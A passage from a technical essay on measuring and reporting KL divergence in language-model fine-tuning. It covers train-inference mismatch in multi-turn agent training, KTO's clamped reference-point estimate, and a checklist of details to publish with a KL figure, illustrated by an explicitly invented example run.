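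KL from the reference model may be the wrong warning sign for models that use tools over many turns. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a command-line terminal, the main problem was drift between the model generating text and the model being trained. Instability increased beyond ten assistant turns and was absent below five. For such a run, the more useful log column is the mismatch between the generation engine and the training program. Some recent recipes, including Kimi K3's, have no reference model, so their logs can't contain KL from one, but anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can still measure the KL between them.

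The clamped value is the one to use when explaining the behaviour of KTO's loss, because it is the reference point in the loss. Values for individual batches are better than the logged average. At step 50 of the invented run, for example, the log shows 0.17, but the reference point is exactly zero in 73 percent of batches. The loss does not use the sampled-text figure of 0.4.

Ethayarajh and colleagues set the reference point to zero when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses. They expect the estimate to approach zero in that case because the policy diverges very little from the reference model. A logged zero would support skipping the estimate, since the loss would be almost the same without it. Testing whether the policy really is that close to the reference model requires fresh responses, because the log also shows zero when the raw average is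 negative.

A PPO or GRPO log is enough for a claim about drift on the training prompts if the rollouts are fresh, the sampling is unrestricted, and the unit and estimator are known. Claims about other prompts need a separate measurement. A KTO log isn't enough for any numerical claim about drift, even with the clamp removed.

### What to report with a KL figure

A reader should be able to fill in the nine rows of the opening table from the paper. The paper should also give the direction of the KL, the number of prompts and responses, the generation settings, the standard error, the mean response length and the share of responses that reached the length limit. This fits in a few lines. For the invented run, it might read:

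> At step 200, KL(policy‖supervised model) was 1.50 ± 0.08 nats per response. We sampled one new response to each of 512 training prompts at temperature 1, without top-k or top-p, and used the log-ratio estimator, unclamped, in 32-bit precision. The mean response length was 240 tokens, and 1 percent of responses reached the 1,024-token limit.

Tang and colleagues give most of this information in a short appendix, including the number of prompts, their source and how the estimator works. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* plots standard errors with its KL values for successive checkpoints, so readers can judge whether a small change is more than noise.

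If the KL value comes from a training log, the paper should state the program and version, the log column and the logging interval. For KTO, it should also give the number of pairs in each estimate, the raw average and the share of batches clamped. Calling the column "KTO's reference-point estimate" would be clearer than calling it "the KL divergence".

Releasing the token IDs and their log-probabilities under both models also helps, because other researchers can then change the unit, try another sampled-token estimator or check whether a few responses dominate the average. For the 512 responses in the example, the log-probabilities would take about 1 megabyte.
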